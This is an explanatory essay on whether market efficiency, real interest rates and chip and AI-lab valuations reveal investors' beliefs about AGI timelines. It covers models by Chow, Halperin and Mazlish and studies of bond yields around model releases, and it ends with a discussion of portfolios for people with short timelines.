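# The efficient market hypothesis and investing on beliefs about AGI timelines

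## What market efficiency claims, and the challenge it poses to people with short timelines

The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) is the claim that the prices of shares, bonds and other financial assets already reflect available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market consistently after allowing for risk. Economists have argued about it for more than half a century. In recent years, people have also applied it to debates about artificial intelligence, because it seems to offer a way to test claims that AI will soon remake the economy.

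Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Economic models more often deal with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. People with short timelines believe one or the other will probably arrive within about ten years. If they are right and market prices do not reflect it, they should be able to make a lot of money, and if they cannot, they may be wrong.

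Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has declared that AGI is already here. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported economists' reply that if explosive growth were coming, interest rates after inflation should show it. A few weeks earlier, in *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen had more bluntly told people who fear an AI catastrophe to buy put options. These are contracts that pay out when share prices fall. Cowen suspects that people hold back from buying them because, deep down, they do not expect things to go so badly.

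### What the hypothesis says

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, saw that nobody could test so general a statement and made it more exact. Write r for the return on a share over the next period and Φ for some body of information. Given Φ, the share has an expected return that makes up for its risk. Subtract that from what the share actually earns:

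z = r − E(r | Φ)

The remainder z is the return above what the risk taken would normally earn. Investors call this excess return alpha. In an efficient market, z averages zero for anyone who trades on Φ alone. A share whose risk warrants a return of 7 percent a year may still return 30 percent, but the hypothesis rules out any method based on Φ alone that earns excess returns on average.

The hypothesis has three forms, which differ in what the information set Φ contains. In the weak form, Φ contains only past prices, so studying charts does not help investors beat the market. The semi-strong form adds all public information, which today would include benchmark scores and published forecasts of AI progress. The strong form adds private information, such as what an engineer knows about an AI lab's unreleased model. Short timelines rest mostly on public information, so the semi-strong form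 is the one that challenges people who invest on them.

Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms of the efficient market hypothesis (EMH) and only a little against the strong form, but he still called it an "extreme null hypothesis" that nobody should expect to be literally true. He also noted that disagreement among investors does not make a market inefficient unless some of them consistently judge the information better than market prices reflect it. Short timelines among many AI researchers are therefore not evidence against the EMH unless the researchers beat the market by trading on them.

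In online debates about AI, people generally rely on a weaker claim, that an amateur should not expect to beat an index fund, which holds shares of every company in a market in proportion to the company's total value. Part of the case is arithmetic. All investors together own the whole market, so the average dollar earns the market's return before costs, and dollars invested through research and frequent trading earn less on average after those costs. *The efficient markets hypothesis*, an online course chapter, adds older evidence that most professional funds and households trail the index. The claim could hold even if prices were often badly wrong, as long as amateurs could not tell in which direction.

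### Why efficiency is hard to test and cannot be complete

Any test of market efficiency also tests a model of what prices ought to be, which economists call the joint hypothesis problem. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* gives the example of a company that far exceeds its earnings target. Nobody can say whether its share price should double or triple without a model of how earnings turn into prices. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, a sequel to his earlier review, conceded that when returns look odd, there is no clean way to separate market inefficiency from flaws in the model. Likewise, someone who treats low interest rates as evidence against AGI needs a model of what rates would do if investors expected AGI, and so does someone who says the market has missed AGI.

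The evidence on market efficiency is also much better over days than over years. Event studies, which track prices around an announcement, come closest to avoiding the joint hypothesis problem, and Fama found them mostly favorable to efficiency. In the 1980s Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers described markets in which prices move far from true value and take years to come back, even though daily returns look almost random. Tests on three- to five-year returns should detect such swings, but sixty years of data contain only twelve non-overlapping five-year periods. When Fama and Kenneth French left out the years 1926 to 1940, the strong signs of reversal disappeared. AGI timelines are forecasts over five, ten or thirty years, so the good record of markets on overnight news is only weak evidence about how well they price AGI.

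A deeper reason prices cannot reflect all information is that gathering it costs money. Suppose a study of chip orders costs a fund $1 million. If share prices revealed the findings as soon as the fund began to trade, investors who had paid nothing would do just as well, and nobody would pay for the next study. But then prices would not reflect such findings, and a study would be worth buying again. Grossman and Stiglitz described this paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) and proposed a solution. In their model, traders can pay to learn part of an asset's future return. Those who don't pay try to infer this information from the price, but random changes in the asset's supply make the price an imperfect guide. Traders keep buying information until those who pay do no better, after the cost, than those who don't.

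Any believable form of the EMH allows some people to earn a return on what they know, as a kind of wage. In Fama's later version, prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it would cost more than it brings in. An engineer who has learned about AI on the job has already covered much of that cost. Someone who has read freely available forecasts has less reason to expect such a return, unless other investors have not bothered to read them.

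A trader who is right about a price can still run out of money before the market reaches it. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) begins with a trade that looks almost free of risk. Two exchanges list the same contract for future delivery of German government bonds, at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits DM6,500 as security, expecting to make DM5,000 when the prices meet. But if the Frankfurt price first climbs to DM250,000, the exchange will demand another DM5,000 at once. A trader who cannot meet this margin call, a demand for more collateral after losses, must close the trade at a loss despite having been right. The danger comes from leverage, which means investing with borrowed money or derivatives so that gains and losses multiply. Here the trader holds positions worth DM485,000 with only DM6,500 of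 their own capital, which is leverage of about 75.

Professional traders mostly invest other people's money, which makes mispricing harder to correct. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, pessimists push an asset's price below its true value while a few informed traders buy it. The price equals the true value minus the pessimism plus the informed traders' money. In a made-up example, the asset is worth 100, pessimism subtracts 30 and informed traders invest 10, so the price is 80. If pessimism then deepens to 40, the informed traders lose money. Their clients cannot see why and withdraw an amount equal to the loss, and the price falls to about 67. The traders' fund has shrunk by a third just as the return from holding the asset until its price reaches its true value has risen from 25 to 50 percent. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. The model may also matter to people with short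 timelines because, in it, a correct minority with 10 to invest moves the price by only 10.

### A forecast, or a limit on profit

People use the EMH in two ways when arguing about AI. They use it as a forecast, reasoning that investors don't expect AGI soon and so we shouldn't either. They also use it to argue that nobody can beat the market by trading on their beliefs about AGI, whatever those beliefs are. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish drew on both ideas in *AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 essay that prompted several replies. They judged long-term interest rates to be far too low for a world that expects transformative AI. In their view, readers could either trust the market and lengthen their timelines, or distrust it and trade to earn the excess return.

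Their case for the forecast includes an example from the 1950s, when the economist Armen Alchian, then at the research organization RAND, wanted to know which metal the United States had used in its hydrogen bomb tests. Shares in lithium producers had risen 461 percent after the tests became public, while shares in the producers of rival metals had stayed flat. Alchian wrote a paper identifying the metal as lithium, and RAND's leadership suppressed it. This was an impressive feat of aggregation, but forecasting AGI is harder, because in Alchian's case some people already knew the secret and the bomb had already gone off. Markets also sometimes react late. American shares reached a record high on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China had locked down Wuhan.

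The two uses also conflict. Prices become good forecasts because informed people profit by trading on what they know. If no trade on AGI could ever be profitable, perhaps because AGI would make money worthless first, informed people would not bother to trade, and prices would not reflect what they know. So if believers in short timelines cannot profit for this kind of reason, the price cannot be read as a forecast. The main exception is a price that ordinary savers move by changing how much they save, as they can with interest rates.

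### "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?"

The economist Deirdre McCloskey called this the American question and gave it a chapter in *If You're So Smart*. According to a review by FEE, the Foundation for Economic Education, McCloskey aimed it at economists who claim to know where interest rates are heading, and who, if they did know, would be busy phoning in instructions to trade. Put to a person with short timelines, the question has four premises:

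1. Your belief about AGI differs from the one built into market prices.
2. If your belief is true, some asset has the wrong price today.
3. A trade on that asset pays while money still matters to you.
4. You have the capital to make the trade, and can hold it until it pays.

A person for whom all four hold should expect to do better than other investors. If years pass without that happening, the belief starts to look doubtful.

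If prices already allow for AGI, even an investor who is entirely right about it will earn an ordinary return. The same is true of anyone who expects AGI by 2030 and owns an index fund. If Nvidia makes up 8 percent of the market's value, it makes up 8 percent of the fund, and the fund's owner gains from a boom in AI shares along with everyone else who holds it. This is consistent with the EMH and is not a bet against the market. An investor who puts more than 8 percent into Nvidia, and so holds less of something else, is making such a bet. Marginal Revolution dismisses long positions, those that gain when prices rise, as "easy bets" that earn a normal return for their risk even if the investor's beliefs are wrong. That description suits an index fund, but it is less fair to someone with half their savings in chip makers, who has taken on a risk that a wider spread of shares would remove.

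A belief about when AGI will arrive also doesn't by itself imply a view about any price. The writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it kills everyone. Betting on a crash would be a terrible idea in the likelier case of a boom, and pointless if everyone died. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, similarly observes that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised buying shares, including Nvidia's. For an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Cowen is therefore testing most of these people for the wrong trade, though his test is reasonable for anybody who thinks a slow and visible catastrophe is the most likely outcome. Buying shares isn't an obvious trade for optimists either. Chow and colleagues note that successful AI could lower share prices, because higher interest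 rates make future dividends worth less today. Someone who is right about when AGI will arrive can't trade on that belief unless some price moves reliably with its arrival.

Timing is a harder problem for believers in short timelines. A ticket that pays $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives, when everyone is either dead or too rich to care, is worthless to its last owner, so nobody should buy it the day before, or the day before that. A believer who can buy only such tickets can't profit from being right. Cowen replies in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that trouble would show before the end, and that traders could profit from the early signs. Cowen argues that anyone who denies this must predict that decades of further evidence will persuade no investors, which is an odd thing to think about one's own argument. This reply seems right against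 people who insist on total surprise, but it is weaker against those who expect only a few weeks of warning. The ticket also covers only the extreme outcomes. If AI makes some people rich and others redundant, money will still matter, perhaps more than before. Borrowing to spend now avoids the timing problem, since it doesn't depend on other investors ever changing their minds.

Small savings also limit how much an investor can gain from being right. A student who triples $20,000 by buying the right shares has $60,000, which isn't enough to be rich. Leverage would increase the gain but expose the student to margin calls like the bond trader's. Cowen's put options avoid margin calls because the buyer can lose only the purchase price, but few people can keep spending the suggested $5,000 or $10,000 a year. Over ten years without a payoff, that comes to $50,000 or $100,000.

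How strongly a believer's failure to get rich counts against the belief depends on how likely they were to get rich if they were right. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that all four premises hold, that half of the people with a correct unusual belief get rich, and that one in ten of those with a mistaken belief gets rich anyway. If the belief starts with a 50 percent chance of being true, learning that a believer is not rich lowers that to 36 percent. Now suppose that most believers lack the capital or cannot hold their positions long enough, so that only 15 percent of those who are right get rich. Learning that a believer is not rich then lowers the probability only to 49 percent. Not being rich is therefore much stronger evidence against the belief of a fund manager, who is more likely to have capital and be able to hold a position, than against that of a graduate student.

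## What interest rates reveal about expected AI timelines

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Yields on TIPS, government bonds whose value rises with consumer prices, measure it in the United States. Someone who buys a 30-year TIPS at a yield of 1.6 percent and holds it to maturity earns 1.6 percent a year more than inflation. Chow and colleagues chose this rate because they think it should rise whether investors expect AI to make people rich or to kill them. Those expectations could move share prices up or down.

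### Why expecting AGI should raise rates

Their argument rests on the Ramsey rule, a standard equation in economics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of the economy. The term ρ measures how much less people value the future than the present, partly from impatience and partly because they may not live to see it. The term σ measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. When σ is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar.

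Suppose ρ is 1 percent, σ is 1 and the economy grows by 2 percent a year. The real interest rate is then 3 percent. If everyone learns that growth is about to jump to 30 percent, the rate rises to 31 percent. Someone who earns $50,000 this year and expects $65,000 next year has little reason to save and would rather borrow against next year's pay. When everyone feels this way, no one will lend $100 for less than $131 back a year later.

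Extinction risk raises the rate through ρ. Suppose someone sees a 50 percent chance that humanity will die out next year and can borrow $10 at zero interest. They expect to repay only $5 on average, because half the time nobody will be around to repay the loan. The expected repayment equals the amount borrowed only when the rate reaches 100 percent. Similarly, a 2 percent yearly chance of extinction adds about 2 points to the rate. A disaster that people expect to survive lowers the rate, because they save more to prepare for it.

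There is decent evidence that higher expected growth raises long-term real interest rates, though it comes from ordinary growth rates. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds preceded faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. Those periods overlap and the four economies move together, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), an academic version of the essay, added inflation forecasts for 89 countries and used patents as a source of changes in growth expectations. It also found that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates. Earlier studies, which mostly used short-term rates or rougher measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative link.

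There is almost no direct evidence on how the prospect of extinction affects interest rates. The closest evidence comes from individuals whose life expectancy changed. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives, and people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

### From a timeline to an interest rate

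Chow and colleagues built a model that turns yearly probabilities of transformative AI arriving into an interest rate. Their baseline probabilities are 2 percent a year until 2030, 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052. These come from Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts were then a common benchmark. They assume that the economy grows by 1.8 percent a year until transformative AI arrives, at which point there is a 15 percent chance that everyone dies and an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent.

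With no chance of transformative AI, the 30-year real rate in the model is 2.8 percent. With Cotra's probabilities it is 5.9 percent. Other timelines add more or less to the 2.8 percent:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10 percent by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20 percent by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45 percent by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 points |
| 50 percent by 2032 | 6.5 points |
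| 50 percent by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 percent. The model's predicted rate is too high even without AI, a known fault of such simple models, so the predicted increases are more informative than the levels. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought transformative AI within ten years was very unlikely, since real rates in their data had never gone above 5 percent.

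In all these results, the interest rate rises by roughly the yearly chance that AI arrives. A 50 percent chance within five years is about 13 percent a year, and it raises the rate by 13 percentage points. A 50 percent chance within ten years is just under 7 percent a year, and it raises the rate by 6.5 points. Lenders in the model treat the arrival of AI almost like a default, and want extra interest to make up for it, because money repaid afterward goes to people who are either dead or so rich that it is worth little to them. For the same reason, the rate depends little on how dangerous AI is. Raising the chance that it kills everyone from zero to 100 percent moves the rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent. The argument therefore depends on a dollar being nearly worthless to bondholders once AI has arrived.

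### How a bet on rising rates has done

Chow and colleagues advised readers who disagreed with the market to bet on higher interest rates, which reduce the value of existing bonds. They suggested selling short a fund of long-term TIPS, which means borrowing its shares, selling them and buying them back later. The fund had a duration of 20, meaning it would lose about 20 percent of its value for each percentage point that rates rose, so a three-point rise would cut its value by about 60 percent. Chow and colleagues estimated that $1 trillion or more was at stake across the whole Treasury market.

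Rates did rise, but by less than half that much. The 30-year TIPS yield was about 2.95 percent on 24 September 2026 (Kotok, 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*), which is 1.35 percentage points above its level at the end of 2022. An auction in August had produced a yield of 2.973 percent, the highest since the Treasury resumed selling 30-year TIPS in 2010 (Tipswatch, 2026, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*). The ten-year TIPS yield was also 2.95 percent on 3 December (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

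Someone who sold $10,000 of the fund short in January 2023 would have gained about $2,500 from the rise of 1.35 points by late September 2026. But a short seller also owes the income on the borrowed shares. This came to about $800 for the real yield, which averaged a little over 2 percent a year, and roughly $1,300 for inflation compensation. That left about $400, plus any interest the broker paid on the cash from the sale, which might have added $1,500. The short seller was right about the direction and made some money, but American shares rose by about 90 percent before dividends over the same period.

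The rise also had many causes. DoubleLine's *the parallel rise in real and nominal yields* attributes 107 of the 114 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) that the ordinary 30-year yield gained after 2023 to the real rate, so investors have barely changed their long-run inflation forecasts. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported several explanations from investors. The US government is running a deficit of about 6 percent of GDP, central banks no longer buy bonds, and traders expect them to raise short-term rates. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had also sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice their total for 2025. Tipswatch attributed most of the 2026 rise to an inflation shock, and Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, linked September's jump to fear of inflation and a strong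 economic report.

The part of the rise in rates that comes from expected growth is a better measure of beliefs about AI than the part that comes from technology companies' borrowing. That borrowing would raise rates even if every lender thought of AI as an ordinary technology, because the companies compete with other borrowers for the same savings. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). If AI explained a fifth of the whole rise since 2022, it would have added 0.27 percentage points, less than the 0.5 points that even a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds in Chow and colleagues' model.

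### Who would push the rate up?

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody has a reason to correct the interest rate, because the winnings could come too late to be useful, as with the ticket that pays out the day after transformative AI arrives. The rate could then stay low regardless of what well-informed people believe.

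Chow and colleagues reply that the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be years before AGI. If a hedge fund expects AGI in 2032 and the others come to agree in 2029, it has three years to spend its profit. They also doubt, as Cowen does, that traders would miss every sign of what was coming. As of late 2026, bond strategists already discuss AI. Still, falling rates could force the fund to abandon the bet before other investors change their minds.

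Their other answer is to borrow and spend now, or to save less, which works even if the market never corrects. A donor who expects AGI in 2032 could borrow today to pay for AI safety research, and a couple with the same belief could stop paying into a pension. If enough people did this, savings would shrink and the rate would rise without any trader making a profit. I think this answers the objection in principle, but in practice households can't borrow as cheaply as the government, and they have to repay the loan if they turn out to be wrong.

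The rate also depends on how much money believers have. A thousand AI researchers who stop saving will not move a market worth many trillions of dollars. Some bondholders also don't act on forecasts. Kotok suspects that many owners of long-term Treasury bonds hold them to match payments they must make decades from now, and so would not sell even when the Treasury offered to buy. A low rate therefore shows that the people and institutions with most of the money don't expect transformative AI soon, or don't act as if they do, but it doesn't show that they have thought about it carefully.

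### Does news of AI progress raise rates?

All of this assumes that interest rates rise when investors become more optimistic about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested that assumption in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, and the evidence in the July 2026 version points the other way. They looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

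Many other things move bond yields, so the two economists tested how often such a fall would occur by chance. In one test they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured the yield changes around those. In another they kept the release dates and shifted the yield data forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The typical forecast for general AI moved earlier after 17 of the releases and later after 13.

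The table gives their p-values, corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

| Releases | Window on each side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 trading days | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 trading days | 0.132 | 0.150 |
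| 17 with earlier forecasts | 15 trading days | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 30 trading days | 0.040 | 0.120 |

The result across all releases is fairly convincing over 15 days but not significant over 30. It is stronger for releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner, and the other 13 show no significant change. Dropping any single release changes the pattern little, but dropping certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant.

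The size of the effect is harder to believe. Thirty lasting falls of 10 basis points would total 3 percentage points, but the 30-year real yield rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.58 percent in December 2025, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. To produce that rise despite the falls, other factors would have had to raise the yield by about 4 points. More than half of the releases also came out in 2025, so their windows overlap heavily, and a regression can only partly separate their effects.

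Daniel Björkegren, who built on an earlier version of the study, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their makers can run, but rose around open-weight releases, which anyone can download. A theory in which all AI progress moves rates in the same direction cannot explain this.

Economists have offered several explanations for the falls in yields. In the simplest model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or a world without scarcity. Both would be odd reactions to faster AI progress. The size of the implied change is also odd, since each release would have had to lower expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points across all 30 releases.

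Caleb Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) explains the falls through inequality. If workers who own no shares expect AI to enrich shareholders and lower wages, they save more and put the money in safe bonds. In Maresca's model, the economy can grow by 11 percent a year with interest rates near zero. This undermines the assumption that a dollar is worth little to bondholders after AI arrives, because a dollar is worth more than before to a worker who has lost a job. Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, replying that rich people's choices have the most influence on the rate and that 30 percent growth could not happen without benefiting nearly everyone. But their reply is weaker if the rich hold mainly shares and leave safe bonds to others.

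Maresca's earlier model, from 2025, gives the opposite result. In that model, a household's share of the income from AI depends on its wealth when AI arrives, and interest rates rise. Whether rates rise or fall thus depends on who gains from AI and how, which nobody yet knows.

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest instead that AI makes government debt safer. Faster growth would raise tax revenue, so lenders would ask for less compensation for the risk of default. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this. The price of insurance against a US government default barely changed around the releases, and corporate bond yields fell too. However, AI could also make companies safer borrowers, so the idea remains possible.

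### How far low rates count against short timelines

The ten-year TIPS yield is the closest match to a belief in AGI within ten years. Under the assumptions of Chow and colleagues' model, a 50 percent chance of transformative AI in that time should add about five percentage points to the yield. The effect is smaller than on a 30-year bond because AI that arrives in the ninth year has little time to make people richer before the ten-year bond matures. The actual yield is 2.95 percent, so if investors held this belief, the yield without AI would have to be about minus 2 percent. The ten-year yield did fall below minus 1 percent in early 2022, but with today's deficits and no central bank buying, minus 2 percent is very hard to believe. A yield near 3 percent can also be explained without AI, since the Treasury paid 3.465 percent on 30-year TIPS in October 2001.

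So bondholders as a group almost certainly don't expect AI that soon kills everyone or makes nearly everyone rich. That should lengthen the timelines of someone who trusts investors to judge such things, but only moderately, because investors have little practice pricing unprecedented events. Low rates are much weaker evidence against a future in which AI arrives soon and most of the gains go to shareholders, because rates might then stay low even if every investor expected it. Inequality can't explain low rates if investors expect extinction, since workers and shareholders alike would have little reason to save.

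## What chip and AI-lab valuations reveal, and which portfolios follow from short timelines

Many people look to Nvidia's share price, rather than bond yields, for signs of what investors expect from AI. A share price can be used to estimate how much profit a company must make to justify it, but it is a much poorer guide to how likely investors think AGI is or how soon they expect it.

### Reading a valuation backwards

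A company is worth whatever its owners will receive from it, discounted because they have to wait and take risks. Suppose it will pay out D next year, its payouts will grow at a rate g forever, and investors require a return of r. Adding up all the discounted payouts gives its value:

V = D / (r − g)

Rearranging this to D = V(r − g) gives the payout needed to justify a given price. If investors want an 8 percent return and expect long-run growth of 4 percent, a company worth $5 trillion must pay out $200 billion next year. Its owners then get 4 percent in cash and 4 percent from growth.

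Nvidia was worth $3.30 trillion on 4 December 2026, during a one-day fall of 9 percent, according to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026), a Chinese news flash. At the same rates, it must pay out $132 billion a year to justify that price. In November it reported quarterly net income of $65.3 billion, or $261 billion a year at that pace, almost twice the required payout. Without any growth, this profit would be worth about $3.3 trillion at 8 percent. Present profits would therefore justify the price without AGI if they lasted, and investors seem to expect them to fall. In early October, Nvidia was close to a value of $6 trillion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). Even then, the required payout was about $240 billion a year, less than the $261 billion.

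Nvidia's share price depends on AI remaining a very large business. Its profits come from companies that are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and those companies would stop if AI earned them nothing.

Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to value because both make operating losses. Anthropic sold its first public shares in November at $83 each, valuing it at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). In September OpenAI wanted a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed too little interest, and it is now seeking money at $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). If investors require an 8 percent return and payouts grow 4 percent a year, Anthropic would have to pay out $60 billion next year and OpenAI $50 billion to justify these values.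 If the payouts start only in the sixth year, the first ones must be $88 billion and $73 billion.

Investors usually want an annual return of more than 8 percent from young companies that lose money. At 12 percent, Anthropic's first payout in year six would have to be $211 billion. That would be an enormous commercial success, but Nvidia already earns more. OpenAI's valuation is also weaker evidence than a public company's share price, because investors who think it is too high cannot short a private company.

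Share prices often move for reasons unrelated to AI progress. Nvidia's value rose by about a third, or nearly $1 trillion, on 23 November without any news about when AGI will arrive. Its board had brought back Jensen Huang that day, eleven days after he resigned (Hong, 2026, *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*).

### Why a price does not reveal a probability

Suppose a company would be worth 3 without AGI and trades at 5. If AGI would make it worth 13, the price implies a 20 percent chance of AGI, because 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 3 = 5. If AGI would make it worth 103, the same price implies only a 2 percent chance. A commenter on an appendix to Chow and colleagues' essay pointed out that the value without AGI is just as uncertain. If it is 4.5 instead of 3, the 20 percent chance falls to about 6 percent. The price also doesn't reveal when investors expect AGI, since at a discount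 rate of 8 percent, 13 today is worth the same as 28 in ten years.

In that appendix, Chow and colleagues called it futile to extract expectations about AI from share prices, partly because shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone. But cash would be worthless too, so an investor choosing between shares and cash can ignore extinction, however likely it is. Shareholders could also lose if humanity survives, because governments might tax or seize the profits and rivals might compete them away. If this happens in half of the futures with AGI and leaves the shares worth nothing, their average value with AGI is 6.5 instead of 13. The price of 5 then implies a 57 percent chance of AGI.

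Faster growth can also lower share prices by raising interest rates. Under the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, with ρ at 1 percent and σ at 2, the interest rate r is 5 percent when the economy's growth rate g is 2 percent a year. A company whose payouts grow with the economy is then worth 33 times next year's payout. When growth is 30 percent, r is 61 percent and the company is worth only about 3 times next year's payout. If σ is 1, it is worth 100 times the payout in both cases. The economist John Cochrane, whom Chow and colleagues cite, thinks higher growth lowers share prices in reality.

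Some readers of the appendix replied that one should compare chip makers with the rest of the market, since higher interest rates hurt both. This correction is sensible, and chip makers probably would outperform the average company if investors came to expect AGI. But we don't know by how much, so the implied probability remains unknown. Chow and colleagues also objected in 2023 that the labs most likely to build AGI might not be publicly traded. This objection matters less now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares.

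Investors may also pay extra for AI shares as insurance against losing their wages. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, modeled a household that faces a small yearly chance of a sudden leap in AI. If the leap happens, total consumption rises by 50 percent, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25 percent less. AI companies' dividends more than triple at the same time. The household values a payment most when it is poor, so it bids up AI shares. With a 1 percent yearly chance of the leap, the price of AI shares relative to their dividends is roughly double that of other shares.

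This could make a small probability look large. In Chen's main example, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after the leap. If that also holds for the company that trades at 5 and would be worth 13 with AGI or 3 without it, the implied chance of AGI is about 8 percent instead of 20. If a dollar is instead worth a tenth as much after AGI, because everyone is rich, the implied chance is 71 percent. AI agents wrote most of Chen's paper, and Chen says in the preface that a later result about slowing AI development contains an error. The insurance argument doesn't depend on that result, but the doubling depends on the chosen numbers.

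AI companies may be overpriced, and growth could still follow. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes a case in which investors overpay for AI companies, the high prices encourage investment, and the resulting data centers and equipment permanently raise output. In hindsight, the prices would appear to have predicted the boom, although they had helped to cause it.

### What AI spending implies about growth

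Companies' investment is better evidence of future growth than their share prices, because managers who build data centers must expect to earn the money back. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses this idea to estimate future growth. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022, forecast about $755 billion for 2026 and might invest $1,090 billion in 2027.

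The two economists assume that companies keep building until the last dollar invested just breaks even, and that the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. They can therefore infer from a surge in investment how much productivity has risen. To justify the spending expected in 2027, productivity in the AI sector must have risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level. That increase adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030 even if AI improves no further. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment Productivity Growth*, Jessica Wachter compared the yearly effect with that of the 1990s computer boom.

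To allow for further progress, the paper adds two years in which there is a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size. In the most extreme case, GDP gains 58 points by 2030 according to the paper's abstract, or about 40 according to its introduction. After 2030, the paper puts the chance of a jump at about 4 percent a year, and expected long-run growth is about 7 percent a year.

The 5 points are the best supported of these numbers, since they come fairly directly from spending. They would still be too high if companies are overbuilding for fear of falling behind each other. The 50 percent chance is an assumption that produces outcomes as varied as the industry's forecasts. The 4 percent comes from share prices, so it has all the problems described above.

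Wachter and Wachter's model also weakens the argument from low interest rates. Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, raising expected growth from 2 to 7 percent would raise the real rate by 5 percentage points. In their model, the safe rate rises by only about half a point, because growth is so uncertain that people save more to protect themselves. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises by about 3 points. Low rates may therefore be compatible with high expected growth if investors are very unsure of it.

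### Portfolios for short timelines

People with short timelines who discuss investing on online forums mostly propose buying shares in the companies that would build AGI or supply its chips. A typical list contains Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia and others. They argue that these companies will gain at the expense of other companies if AGI goes well, and that no portfolio will help if it goes badly.

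Inventing AGI is less closely tied to rewarding shareholders than such lists suggest. One forum user divided about $10,000 among Google, Microsoft and Facebook according to how many papers each had published at two AI conferences. Paper counts might be a fair guide to which company reaches AGI first, but they don't show whether its shareholders would keep the profits.

Other investors prefer call options, which give the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date. These magnify gains, and buyers can lose only what they paid for the option. The longest options on the shares forum users prefer last a little over three years, so someone who expects AGI in 2032 would have to keep buying new ones. Investors can also sell short the companies that AI will harm. Shares in Chegg, which sells homework help, fell by about 45 percent after it reported losing sign-ups to ChatGPT. Finding another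 company like Chegg requires a view about that company's customers, which an investor can't get from a belief about AGI timelines.

Forum users also objected that betting on higher interest rates pays less than owning Nvidia. If real rates rose by 3 points, a fund that shorts long-term government bonds with 3x leverage would gain about 162 percent. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' appendix noted that Nvidia had gained as much in less than a year. Spread over ten years, the fund's gain is about 10 percent a year, roughly what ordinary shares have earned. The fund also loses heavily if rates don't rise. If an investor had a 50 percent chance of the 162 percent gain and otherwise lost 80 percent, $10,000 would grow on average to $14,100 in ten years, or 3.5 percent a year.

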